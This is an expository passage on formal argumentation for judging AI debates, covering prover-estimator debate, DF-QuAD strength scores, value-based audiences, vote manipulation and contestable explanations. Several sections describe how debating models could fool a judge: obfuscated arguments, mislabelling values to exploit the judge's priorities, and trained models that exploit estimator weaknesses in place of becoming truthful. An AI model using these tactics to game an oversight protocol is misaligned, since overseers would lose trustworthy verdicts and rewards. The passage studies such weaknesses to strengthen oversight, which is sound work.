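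Suppose the bridge is safe, and Alice supports this with three sound inspections and a majority rule. Bob falsely puts the probability that the bridge is safe at 0.2, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob then rates each inspection at 1, the majority rule gives 1 and Alice gains 0.8, multiplied by the weight for that round. Bob can avoid this loss by rating each inspection at about 0.29, which gives a majority a probability of about 0.2. But Alice then picks one inspection and says "too low" again. The judge confirms that the inspection is sound, and she gains 0.71 at a higher weight.

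Suppose the bridge is unsafe and Alice defends its safety with the two claims about the weld. Bob puts the main claim at 0 and "the weld is sound" at 0.5. He puts the second claim at 0 if the draw makes the weld sound, and at 1 if it doesn't. The result is always 0, the same as his estimate for the main claim, so Alice gains nothing. She must then pick one of the two claims, and Bob rates each at 0.5 overall. If she can't tell which is false either, she is as likely to lose 0.5 as to gain it, so Bob avoids a loss on average without finding the flaw.

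Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any strategy Alice chooses, there is a Bob whose estimates she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice has to split claims into only a few subclaims at a time. Her average reward is then proportional to how often her answers are correct, apart from a negligible difference. If she chooses her strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, she does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

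An honest Alice must also be able to earn her reward, and the proof that she can requires her argument to be stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the estimates for its subclaims can cause only a limited error in the result. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the result can be off by at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures the argument's sensitivity. For a sound argument that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100. Bob can then deny a true conclusion with very little penalty by acting as though one unknown step were wrong, which puts each estimate off by only 0.01 but lowers the result from 1 to 0.

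### How far this solves the problem

Prover-estimator debate protects the judge against obfuscated arguments, but it may not reward a sound argument that depends on every step. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell these two kinds of argument apart, which the protocol doesn't provide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail on some questions even when both debaters know the answer. They suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and using the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

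Gathering several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a vote can make an argument more stable. But the safety guarantee then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still do well with some false answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the original main theorem.

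In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first full test with trained language models. They used two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as prover and estimator. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages of text, and larger models replaced the human judge. The estimator learned from the accuracy of its estimates, and the prover earned rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into debates that revealed nothing, and they did not become more truthful.

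Guan and Hou conclude that even if a protocol rewards honesty at equilibrium, ordinary training may not reach that equilibrium. They argue that the small scale of the test doesn't fully explain the failure. Still, a model this small may be unable to break a question into sensible subclaims, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. The theory also requires the estimator's reward to be the opposite of the prover's, and in the test it wasn't. The test is a reason for caution about training, but it gives little evidence about how the protocol would work with strong models.

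*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a simpler protocol. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or choose a subclaim for the next round.

In their example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do, and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counted must be incorrect or fail to support it, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one of those papers at random. If she says that only 50 of the 99 do, a single bad paper could eliminate the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

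For the two-thirds majority, ρ is about 4. With three levels of such claims, a random path catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64, while the full tree has almost a million final claims. The new guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that a protocol can't do substantially better than theirs on these problems if it can consult human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. A long argument in which every step matters will therefore still take a lot of work to check unless researchers can exploit some further structure in how people judge. The result doesn't rule out easier methods for special cases such as formal proofs.

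### Where the numbers come from

Prover-estimator debate and gradual semantics both assign numbers to claims but obtain them differently. DF-QuAD, a gradual semantics, takes its base scores as given, even when a model has rated its own arguments, as in ArgLLM, and nothing penalises a bad score.

In prover-estimator debate, the numbers come from an opponent, Bob, who loses if he gets them wrong. His estimate for a claim must agree with his estimates for its subclaims, and a human judge eventually checks one of them. DF-QuAD has no second estimate to compare with the strength it computes. The payoffs give Bob a reason to estimate honestly only if Alice can find his mistakes, and they can't correct errors that the human judges consistently make.

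A formal judge could use part of this method by having the opponent set the base scores, letting the other side challenge one, and rewarding both according to what a person finds when checking that score. The scores would then have to represent the probability that a statement is true, which is a narrower meaning than argument strength.

### What an explicit graph can still reveal

A program can easily search a graph for circular support, which is hard to notice in a long transcript. Suppose one argument is that the steel is sound because the gauge reading is reliable, and another is that the reading is reliable because it matches the sound steel. Under DF-QuAD, if both have base scores of 0.5 and nothing attacks them, each strength must equal 0.5 + 0.5 × the other. The only solution is 1 for both, so the circle raises them to the maximum strength. The judge should look for such circles before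 applying DF-QuAD.

A graph can also show that an argument uses the same premise repeatedly. Suppose Alice says that five inspections found the bridge safe, and the rule requires a majority. If the inspections are independent, at least three must be wrong before the claim fails. If three of them used the same gauge and the graph includes the gauge as a premise, the program can report that one faulty gauge would be enough to defeat the claim. This partly checks the independence that the voting method needs, though it can't reveal a shared source of error that nobody has recorded.

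The deletion test for unanswered arguments would also work on premises, showing how sensitive a verdict is to each one. In the 128-step argument about the bridge, the failure of any one step would reverse the verdict, so the judge could refuse to accept the argument until someone had checked every step. The judge would also refuse a sound argument of the same form until its steps had been checked.

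## Debates about values and the choice of audience

A judge could check every step on both sides of a debate, find no mistake, and still not know who should win. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) gives the example of taxes. Some people want higher taxes to promote equality, and others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would work as intended, and both think equality and enterprise are good. They disagree only about which matters more.

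In a Dung graph the two arguments attack each other, like those about Nixon's pacifism, and *Value-based Argumentation* points out that the standard semantics give no reason to prefer either one.

### Attacks that succeed only for some audiences

Bench-Capon's value-based framework labels each argument with the value it promotes and defines an audience by its ranking of those values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's. If both arguments promote the same value, the attack succeeds for every audience.

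A program judges a debate for one audience by deleting the attacks that fail for that audience and applying a semantics to the remaining graph. If the audience ranks equality above enterprise, the argument for lower taxes can't defeat the argument for higher taxes, so the argument for higher taxes wins. If the audience ranks the values in a strict order and no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, the remaining graph has no cycles. It therefore has exactly one preferred extension, and the grounded semantics gives the same result.

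The main example is a puzzle from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that isn't his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out, and uses some of hers. Four arguments bear on what he may do and what he owes her:

- A: Hal may take the insulin, because people may use someone else's property to save their own lives. (life)
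- B: It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights. (property)
- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he hasn't infringed her rights. (property)
- D: Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he couldn't pay, and he therefore has no duty to pay. (life)

D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. This graph has the same shape as the bridge graph in which nobody answers the calibration objection. Without values, the grounded extension is therefore {B, D} and Hal may not take the insulin, but adding values changes the result.

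| Ordering | Attack that fails | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Life above property | B on A | A, B, D |
| Property above life | D on C | A, C, D |

Both audiences let Hal take the insulin, but only the second makes him pay for it.

Each accepted set contains two arguments that conflict, which never happens in a Dung extension. With property ranked first, the set includes both C, which relies on Hal paying, and D, which implies that he needn't. In *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007) read such a pair as "even though paying is hard on the poor, Hal should pay". In their account, an accepted argument guides action only if every attack it makes succeeds. D's attack on C fails, so D doesn't guide action and Hal has to pay. A judge that prints the accepted set without marking which arguments guide action will appear to contradict itself.

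The values also limit which arguments can change an audience's mind. Suppose someone wants Hal to pay and objects to D on the grounds that poverty is no excuse for theft, which is an argument from property. This objection can't defeat D if the audience puts life first, and it is unnecessary if the audience puts property first, because D's attack on C has already failed. A debater who knows that the judge puts life first would do better to argue from life, for example that Hal has put Carla's life in danger.

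That argument attacks A. Hal's defender can answer with C, since compensating Carla would also remove the danger to her, but C promotes property. If the audience ranks life above property, the answer fails and Hal may not take the insulin that would save his life. He may take it only if the audience ranks property above life, because the answer then succeeds.

Bench-Capon avoids this odd result by adding the fact that Carla had plenty of insulin. He treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first, because rejecting a fact because of one's preferences is wishful thinking. The added fact then defeats the claim that Carla was in danger, and A wins under both orderings again. But if the other side replies that she had very little insulin, the two factual arguments attack each other, and no ranking of life and property can determine which is right.

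### What a judge can report

In the four-argument version, A and D are accepted under both orderings, while B and C are each accepted under only one. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if at least one does, and indefensible if none does. "Objectively" here means only that the argument is accepted however the values are ranked.

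A judge that has settled on one ordering of values can name a single winner. A judge that has not can either name a winner for each audience or report only the points accepted under every ordering and those accepted under none. The second option avoids deciding whose values count, but the report may contain very little, and in the tax debate it would be empty.

The number of strict orderings grows quickly with the number of values. Two values have two orderings, five have 120, ten have about 3.6 million and fifteen have about 1.3 trillion. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that deciding whether an argument is accepted under at least one ordering is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed ordering, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every large case. Deciding whether the argument is accepted under every ordering is about as hard. With five values, this difficulty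 doesn't matter in practice, because a program can apply the grounded rule to all 120 orderings.

### Whose ordering counts

One answer is to let an authority choose the audience. Bench-Capon takes the idea of an audience from the philosopher Chaim Perelman, who held that a court should follow the values that the legislature means to protect. For an AI debate, the authority might be the developer, a regulator or the user who asked the question. In the dialogues that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose, the user ranks the values. If the user can't justify the ranking, the program would look at evidence about consequences, such as studies of whether giving women the right to choose reduces poverty.

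An authority can also start from the verdict it wants and work back to an ordering of values. Bench-Capon and colleagues give a fast procedure that takes a set of arguments and finds an ordering under which exactly those arguments are accepted, or reports that none exists. Given {A, B, D} in Hal's case, for example, it would return life above property. The procedure can show people what they would have to value to reach a given conclusion, but an authority can just as easily use it to justify a verdict after the fact.

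Requiring the authority to publish its ordering before the debate would prevent this. But Bench-Capon and colleagues, following the philosopher John Searle, hold that people usually work out their priorities while deliberating. They therefore describe a dialogue in which the ordering emerges as someone defends the arguments they want to keep. That seems reasonable for a person making up their own mind, but a fixed ordering is safer when verdicts are training rewards, because otherwise a debater could win by persuading the judge to adopt an ordering that favors its side.

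Another answer is to combine the orderings of many people. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, use the example of a debate about banning diesel cars to reduce pollution. The argument for the ban appeals to the environment. One objection is that artisans can't afford new cars, and the reply is that the city can subsidise electric ones. Both appeal to fairness. Another objection is that electric cars need too many charging stations, and the reply is that the city can build some. Both concern infrastructure. The last objection, which appeals to the economy, is that the city can't afford either remedy, and the reply, which appeals to the environment, is that health matters more than money.

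Lisowski and colleagues use the Borda rule to combine the rankings of their three experts, who rank the four values differently. The rule gives a value one point for each value an expert ranks below it and adds up the points across the experts. The table shows the verdicts, assuming the arguments attack one another as their wording suggests, with the last two attacking each other.

| Ranking, from most to least important | Verdict on the ban |
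|---|---|
| Expert 1: economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment | Rejected |
| Expert 2: economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | Accepted |
| Expert 3: fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure | Accepted |
| Combined: economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure | Rejected |

Two of the three experts would ban diesel cars, yet their combined ranking of values rejects the ban. That ranking puts the economy above fairness, which defeats the subsidy, and fairness above the environment, which lets the artisans' objection defeat the ban. A majority holds each of these preferences, but only Expert 1 holds both. Lisowski and colleagues compare the problem to the discursive dilemma, in which a group's votes on the reasons for a verdict conflict with its votes on the verdict.

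The experts could instead combine their graphs, keeping each attack that a majority thinks successful. The combined graph may then match no ranking of the values. Suppose three proposals for the bridge promote safety, economy and convenience, and each attacks the other two. One person ranks the values in that order, another puts economy first, then convenience, then safety, and a third puts convenience first, then safety, then economy. By two votes to one, safety beats economy, economy beats convenience, and convenience beats safety. These attacks form a cycle that no ranking could produce, and the grounded rule accepts none of the proposals. Lisowski and colleagues prove more generally that no method of merging graphs that meets certain natural requirements can always avoid this.

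The judge can also show the verdicts for all orderings of the values side by side. The diesel debate has 24 orderings, but readers don't need to go through them all, because the ban loses only in the six that rank the economy above the environment with at least one of the other two values between them. A value in that position ranks low enough for the cost argument to defeat the remedy and high enough for the original objection to defeat the ban. Readers can see from such a report exactly which of their priorities affect the verdict. They can't infer from it that most people would support the ban, because most people may hold one of the six orderings.

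Showing the orderings seems the best default when a judge advises people who can then decide for themselves. It doesn't produce a training reward or help a town that has to open or close a bridge tomorrow, so someone still has to choose an ordering in those cases.

### Lying about one's values

Combining rankings gives people a reason to misreport them. Expert 2 wants the ban, which loses under the combined ranking. If Expert 2 falsely submits the ranking environment, economy, infrastructure, fairness, the Borda totals become 6 for the economy, 5 for the environment, 4 for fairness and 3 for infrastructure. The environment now outranks fairness, so the artisans' objection fails and the ban wins.

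Replacing the Borda rule won't solve this in general. *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, 2018) considers rules that combine people's strict rankings of at least three values into one ranking. Under any such rule, somebody can gain by lying in some debates, unless the same person's favourite value always comes first or some value can never come first. The proof uses a classic theorem about elections with the same conditions. Lisowski constructs a debate whose verdict depends on which value comes first, so anyone who can manipulate the election can also manipulate the debate.

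A false ranking of values cannot change the verdict on an argument that is accepted under every ordering or rejected under every ordering. Reporting these arguments separately would show readers which parts of the verdict don't depend on the panel's honesty.

### Choosing which perspectives count

An organiser may find it easier to influence the result by choosing the audience than by changing anyone's ranking of values. *Choosing the Lens* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a team that wants approval for a change to a software service. The team can't change how the reviewers for performance, reliability and finance rank their concerns, but it may be able to influence which reviews take place.

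In this model, each argument belongs to a perspective. An attack succeeds only if the attacker's perspective is active and ranks at least as high as the target's. Otherwise the attack is reversed, so the target attacks the attacker. This prevents two conflicting arguments from being accepted together, whereas the ordinary value-based framework accepted both C and D.

Suppose one debater argues that the town should close the bridge because the cracks endanger drivers, and the other replies that the detour would send lorries past a school. Both arguments concern safety, so if nobody answers the reply, it defeats the claim under every ranking. If the organiser leaves safety off the list, the reply loses its force, the rule reverses the attack, and the claim wins. In Sadowski and Chudziak's example, which has four arguments and three perspectives, the target also loses under every ranking when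 all three perspectives are listed, but wins when the organiser leaves out its own perspective.

They prove that when some perspectives are compulsory, finding a winning choice of perspectives is NP-complete even under the grounded rule. Applying the grounded rule to a fixed graph is easy, so the difficulty comes from choosing the perspectives. In a related result about lying, Lisowski shows that if a voting rule makes it hard to find a useful false vote, finding a useful false ranking is hard too. One such rule is the single transferable vote, which eliminates the least popular options in turn.

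Neither result offers much protection in an ordinary debate. Like Maher's result on collusion, both describe how difficult the hardest cases become as the problem grows. A program may still find a successful manipulation in most cases, and in any small case where one exists. Ten optional perspectives allow 1,024 selections, and twenty allow about a million, each of which a program can evaluate quickly. An expert with five values to rank can test all 120 possible submissions. The difficulty also affects auditors, who would have to search the same space to prove that no manipulation was possible.

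Keeping information from the manipulator probably helps more. Expert 2 could calculate a useful lie only by knowing or guessing the other experts' rankings, so the panel could submit its rankings secretly before the debate. An organiser who has to set the list of perspectives in advance can't tailor it to the arguments. If the list is short, the judge can also recompute the verdict leaving out one perspective at a time and report any change.

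### Disputes over the labels

Even when the ordering of values is agreed, someone has to label each argument with a value, and one label can decide the case. Bench-Capon labels C as an argument from property. One could also label it as promoting life, since compensation is what makes it acceptable for Hal to save himself. With that label, D and C share a value, so D defeats C for every audience. If property ranks first, B is then undefeated and defeats A, so Hal may not take the insulin. Both audiences had accepted that he may take it, but that conclusion now depends on the ordering.

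People disagree about this label. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports experiments in which Argentine students read a version of the case. Of 64 students in the first experiment, 38% thought that C promoted only life, 31% chose both values, 30% chose neither, and one student agreed with Bench-Capon. The way students entered their answers also mattered. Only 11% linked D to life alone, but 69% of 62 other students did after the researchers changed the answer format.

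The students rarely reasoned as the framework recommends. Bench-Capon's graph accepts A and D under both orderings, but 59% of the first group counted A among the winners and only 1% counted D. Some may have thought of objections that the graph left out. When the researchers asked the second group for missing arguments, several students pointed out that Carla might urgently need her insulin back, whether or not the person who took it was poor.

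The researchers also tried to predict which arguments each student would accept, using that student's own labels, preferences and views about which arguments defeated which. In the first experiment, predictions from the value-based framework were correct 69.6% of the time, compared with 66.4% for a plain Dung graph and 71.9% for a rule based only on the preferred value. In the second, the same three methods were correct 69.4%, 68.5% and 62.9% of the time. The value-based framework therefore had little or no advantage over a plain graph, and a judge's verdicts may not match what an audience with a given ranking of values would decide.

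One way to handle the disagreement over labels is to allow several labels per argument. In a variant from the same paper, an attack fails only if the target promotes some value that the audience prefers to all of the attacker's values. If C promotes both life and property, A again wins under both orderings. This helps people who think C promotes both values, but not those who think it promotes only life.

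Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, offer another reply: let the debaters argue about the labels and the rankings. They show how to rewrite such a debate as an ordinary Dung graph, so the same semantics can evaluate the whole dispute. This matters for AI debate because a debater that labels its own arguments has an incentive to pick the value the judge ranks highest. For example, it could present an objection about lost trade as one about safety by mentioning ambulances. The opponent can then challenge the label, though someone still has to decide whether the challenge is sound. A program could reduce that work by recomputing the verdict with each disputed label changed and referring a label to a person only if changing it changes the verdict.

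Another objection is that a strict ordering ignores how much of a value is at stake. If safety ranks above convenience, an argument about a minute risk can withstand any attack based on convenience, even one about a detour that adds an hour a day to thousands of people's journeys. Defenders of the framework can reply that the ranking applies only to the debate at hand, so people who find the risk trivial can put convenience first in that debate. This reply fails when the same debate contains both a trivial risk and a serious one, because the same ranking applies to both.

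The experimental paper also describes a version with weights. An argument's strength is the sum, over all its values, of the degree to which it promotes each value times that value's importance. An attack fails if the target is stronger than the attacker. If safety has an importance of 9 and convenience 4, an argument that promotes safety to degree 0.1 has a strength of 0.9, and one that promotes convenience to degree 0.8 has a strength of 3.2. The argument about the detour now defeats the one about the risk. In the second experiment, a version with importance ratings predicted 67.7% of the students' answers, slightly less than the plain ordering, so there is no evidence yet that weights describe people better. Weights also give debaters another number to exaggerate, and people who regard a right as inviolable will object to letting enough convenience outweigh it.

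## Explaining and contesting a computed verdict

One argument for a formal judge is that people can inspect and challenge its verdicts. This combines three properties, and a judge can have one without the others. A verdict is repeatable if the same graph always gives the same result, understandable if a person can see why the rule gave that result, and contestable if a person can challenge a specific part of the graph and have the verdict recomputed.

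A program that computes strengths in a graph with 900 arrows gives the same result every time, but nobody could follow the calculation. A court that publishes its reasons and allows no appeal gives verdicts that people can understand but not contest. Someone who changes scores at random until the verdict reverses has contested it without understanding it.

### Three kinds of explanation

A dispute tree explains why a rule accepted a claim. It starts from the claim, lists every attack on it, gives one successful reply to each attack, and continues until no attack remains. For the three-argument bridge debate, the tree has one branch, from the claim to the remark about paint to the ultrasound result. Each attack needs only one reply, so ten replies are enough to explain why a claim survived ten objections, even if the debaters made thirty replies. If the grounded rule rejects the claim, the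 tree starts from the objection that defeated it. In a deadlock, neither side has a complete tree, and the best explanation is the loop of attacks itself.

With a gradual semantics, people usually want to know how much each argument contributed to the claim's strength. Jin and colleagues' ARGORA system, in which several copies of a model argue about candidate answers, measures this by deleting an argument's arrow and recomputing the claim's strength. In the three-argument bridge debate, with every base score at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.375. Without the attack from the remark about paint, the claim would have 0.5, so the remark contributed −0.125. Without the ultrasound result's attack on the remark, the claim would have 0.25, so the ultrasound result contributed +0.125.

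These contributions add up to zero, yet the claim ended 0.125 below its base score. Jin and colleagues warn that the effects of separate deletions need not add up to the total change, because each depends on what else is in the graph. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) mentions an alternative based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. It averages an arrow's effect over every order in which the arrows could be added. The contributions are then −0.1875 for the remark and +0.0625 for the ultrasound result, which add up to −0.125. The drawback is that an exact answer for 20 arrows can require about a million recomputations.

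The third kind of explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the verdict. ARGORA tries deleting each arrow in turn and reports the one that changes the winner with the least effect on the other strengths. In Jin and colleagues' example, the winning answer rises from a base score of 0.55 to a strength of 0.71, and its closest rival falls from 0.72 to 0.69. The arguments reversed the initial ranking, but Jin and colleagues call the win "fragile" because the margin is narrow.

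If no single deletion changes the winner, they treat this as evidence that the result is robust. But a duplicate can hide how much the result depends on an argument, as it can in the deletion test for unanswered arguments. ARGORA reduces this risk by leaving out most arguments worded much like ones already in the graph.

### A win by 0.026

Han and colleagues explain one of their verdicts this way, for the IQ2 debate on performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The main claim is that the For side would gain more audience support, and a decision model gave it a base score of 0.385. Two of the attacks on the claim, written from the viewpoints of the speakers Richard Pound and George Michael, appealed to emotional anecdotes. Two second-level rebuttals were that such anecdotes may reinforce existing opposition without converting undecided voters.

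When Han and colleagues set the weights of both rebuttals to zero, the claim's final strength was 0.4918, just below the threshold of 0.5. With the rebuttals restored, it was 0.5261, so the method predicted a win for the For side. They removed both rebuttals together, so the test doesn't show whether one would have been enough.

The prediction was correct but depended heavily on the base score. Under the DF-QuAD formula, support exceeded attack by about 0.174 without the rebuttals and 0.229 with them. The table applies these margins to other base scores.

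| Base score of the claim | Strength without the rebuttals | Strength with the rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.463 | 0.499 |
| 0.385 (the decision model's score) | 0.492 | 0.526 |
| 0.5 | 0.587 | 0.615 |

The two rebuttals change the verdict only if the claim's base score is between about 0.351 and 0.395. The claim loses with or without them below that range and wins either way above it. The rebuttals reversed the verdict only because the decision model happened to give the claim a base score of 0.385, and its output included no reason for that number.

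Whether a strength of 0.5261 counts as a win depends on what the judge is for. The For side gained 19 percentage points and the Against side lost 4, so the result wasn't close, and the strength doesn't measure the size of a victory. A judge that forecasts the result has to choose a side of the threshold. But if the judge is ruling on who argued better, the verdict is too sensitive to an unexplained number, and the judge should report it as undecided unless similar margins have proved reliable in the past.

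However, a judge that treats every close result as undecided would lose some of the corrections that make Han and colleagues' method useful, because the method corrected the decision model mostly when that model was unsure. A developer could measure this loss by counting how often verdicts between, say, 0.45 and 0.55 were right in debates with known results. In training, the developer could also use the strength itself as the reward, so that strengths of 0.4918 and 0.5261 would be rewarded almost equally.

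### Changing a part and recomputing

In the three-argument bridge debate, the claim loses because its strength of 0.375 is below the threshold of 0.5. A person who wants the bridge closed could challenge the verdict in several ways.

| Challenge | New strength of the claim |
|---|---|
| Raise the ultrasound result's base score from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.475 |
| Add a second reply to the remark about paint, with a strength of 0.5 | 0.438 |
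| Raise the claim's own base score from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.525 |
| Relabel the remark about paint as support for the claim | 0.625 |

The first two challenges add better evidence about the cracks, and the claim still loses. Raising the claim's base score makes it win without any new evidence. Relabelling the remark about paint also makes it win, although the new label is plainly wrong. The program recomputes the verdict after any change, so someone still has to decide which changes are justified.

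Freedman and colleagues prove that such challenges never move the verdict in the wrong direction. Raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding such an argument, never lowers the claim's strength. But under DF-QuAD, a reasonable challenge may have no effect, because once one attacker has a strength of 1, further attackers make no difference. For Quadratic Energy, they prove the stronger result that a challenge changes the claim's strength except in extreme cases.

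A person can also challenge how relevant one argument is to another. Yin and colleagues give every arrow a weight between 0 and 1, which the rule multiplies by the strength of the argument the arrow comes from. In their method, a user chooses the strength they want a claim to have, and a program looks for weights that produce it.

In the bridge debate, changing the two weights can give the claim any strength from 0.25 to 0.5. Yin and colleagues prove that, in graphs without loops, every value between the lowest and highest attainable strengths is attainable. To find suitable weights, their program changes each weight slightly and measures the effect on the claim's strength. It then adjusts all the weights in the direction that brings the strength closer to the target, and repeats until the strength is within 0.01 of the target.

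They tested the program on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size and three different semantics. The target was always halfway between the lowest and highest attainable strengths. The program reached it every time, in less than 1.5 seconds on average. It also succeeded on all the denser graphs they tried, which had up to 904 arrows, though the slowest group took 12.5 seconds on average.

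Usually many sets of weights give the same result. The claim about the bridge has a strength of 0.45 if the remark about paint has a weight of 0.4 and the ultrasound result's attack keeps its full weight. It also has a strength of 0.45 if the remark has a weight of 0.2 and the attack has a weight of 0, which would mean that the ultrasound has no bearing on whether the cracks are only in the paint. The program can't determine which set is right, because it searches only for weights that give the requested strength.

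### Starting from the verdict one wants

Yin and colleagues' main example is a film recommender. A user who thinks a film's rating of 0.827 should be 0.3 can have the program adjust how much acting, writing and themes count. The user's taste justifies changing those weights, but in a dispute about cracks in steel, wanting a particular verdict is a bad reason to change them.

A partisan could choose a verdict first and then find weights that justify it, as with orderings of values. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.5. Its final strength can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 depending on the weights of the support and the attack, so anyone who controls those two weights can choose the winner.

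One safeguard is to require a reason for each change and let the other side reply. The person who rules on the challenge could see only the two statements and the reasons, which would make it harder for them to tell which side the ruling would help. The challenger could still see the whole graph, which they need to find the parts worth challenging.

ARGORA's correction procedure also starts from a desired verdict. After DF-QuAD picks an answer, the model that coordinated the discussion acts as a holistic judge. It is given the candidate answers and a compressed transcript, but not the graph or its strengths, and assigns a confidence score to each answer. The correction can proceed only if the judge's top answer differs from the graph's and its confidence score is at least as high as the strength of the graph's winner, with both sets of scores rescaled to add up to 1. A program then looks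 for a single arrow whose deletion would make the judge's answer win, favoring deletions that bring the strengths close to the judge's confidence scores and change the graph little.

The correction barely changed accuracy. The reported percentages imply a net gain of two correct answers across the 2,454 questions in the seven test sets: two more on medical questions, one more on graduate-level science, one fewer on a broad test of knowledge, and no net change on the other four sets.

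The procedure also weakens the explanation. It deletes an arrow because the deletion produces the judge's answer, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the argument. A reader who inspected the corrected graph would conclude that the remaining arguments decided the result, when a holistic judge did. Jin and colleagues recognise that changing the graph to match an outside judge may make the system less interpretable, and their program records each correction in its report. It would be simpler to leave the graph alone and report that the judge disagreed.

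### Challenges that carry over to later cases

A successful challenge normally changes only one verdict, so the same mistake can return in the next debate. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with a system called ArgEval, which uses a language model to turn written guidelines into a general argument graph for each possible decision. Each argument has a condition, such as the patient being elderly. For a new case, the system removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold and applies DF-QuAD to the rest. A change to the general graph therefore affects every later case in which the changed argument applies.

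Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They combined four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients, which gave 3,240 recommendations to check. The correct answers came from rules that a cancer specialist had helped write and had reviewed.

For one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, ArgEval ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. Dejl and colleagues found that the graph for the high dose contained sound objections, but the supporting arguments outweighed them. They raised the objections' base scores slightly and lowered those of the supporting arguments. The graph for surgery already contained the right objections, but the model hadn't applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, so the researchers clarified two of the descriptions it used.

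These changes, prompted by one patient, raised the share of acceptable scores across all 3,240 recommendations from 80.1% to 87.8%, a gain of about 250 recommendations. This shows that a person can find a fault in a graph and fix it for other cases. But the corrected graphs only matched the same language model asked directly, which scored 87.75%. Dejl and colleagues had also deliberately chosen a version of ArgEval with moderate accuracy, which left room for improvement. The 360 patients were combinations of a few characteristics, so many closely resembled the one who prompted the changes.

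Mistakes carry over to other cases too. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 88% across the versions of ArgEval, probably because a fault in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to. In AI debate, a developer could reuse a rule such as "an ultrasound result needs a calibration record". If someone persuaded the developer to adopt a biased rule, it would distort the rewards in thousands of training debates. The developer should test each change on old debates with known answers before adopting it, and keep a record of the change so that others can reverse it.

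### What the explanation leaves out

Dejl and colleagues call the graph an inherently "faithful" explanation, meaning that it shows how the system actually reached its recommendation. It is faithful to the calculation, but it doesn't show how a language model chose the arguments, drew the arrows or set the base scores. A reader can verify that an attacker of strength 0.7 lowered a claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.15, but can't tell from the graph why the model gave the attacker 0.7.

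Some systems give a little more detail. In Ng and colleagues' method, a model assesses an argument's relevance, factual accuracy and ambiguity, then picks one of seven labels from "certain" to "uncertain", and a fixed table converts the label into a number. In ARGORA, the base score is the average of three ratings, for relevance to the task, supporting evidence and logical soundness. A challenger who sees that an argument was rated low for evidence knows to supply better evidence, but still can't see why the model gave that rating.

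ARGORA's scores also depend on the instructions given to the model. Jin and colleagues found that models tended to give extreme scores and to rate most arguments between 0.8 and 1, so they told the model to treat 0.5 as the normal score for an adequate argument and to expect most scores to fall between 0.3 and 0.7. A 0.7 from ARGORA means something different from a 0.7 given without that instruction, and a reader who sees only the graph can't know this.

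Asking the model to explain its score may not help. Dejl and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning a model writes out can omit factors that affected its answer. A challenger can instead test the model, for example by rewording an argument without changing its meaning and checking whether the score changes. This won't reveal the model's reasons either, but it can show that a score depends on something irrelevant.

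Size is another obstacle. Dejl and colleagues limited their graphs to two layers of arguments, partly to spare users effort. A dispute tree can grow quickly even though it needs only one reply per attack. If a claim faces five attacks, and each reply faces five more, the tree has 61 arguments after the second round of replies. ARGORA's automatic report has 23 entries, from base scores to possible deletions, which may suit an auditor but is long for someone who only wants to know why their side lost.

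A program could show the claim and its main attacks first and let the reader open the branches they doubt. Ranking attacks by contribution seems a reasonable way to choose which to show first, but if the program measures contributions by deleting one argument at a time, duplicated arguments will rank too low.

### Testing explanations on people

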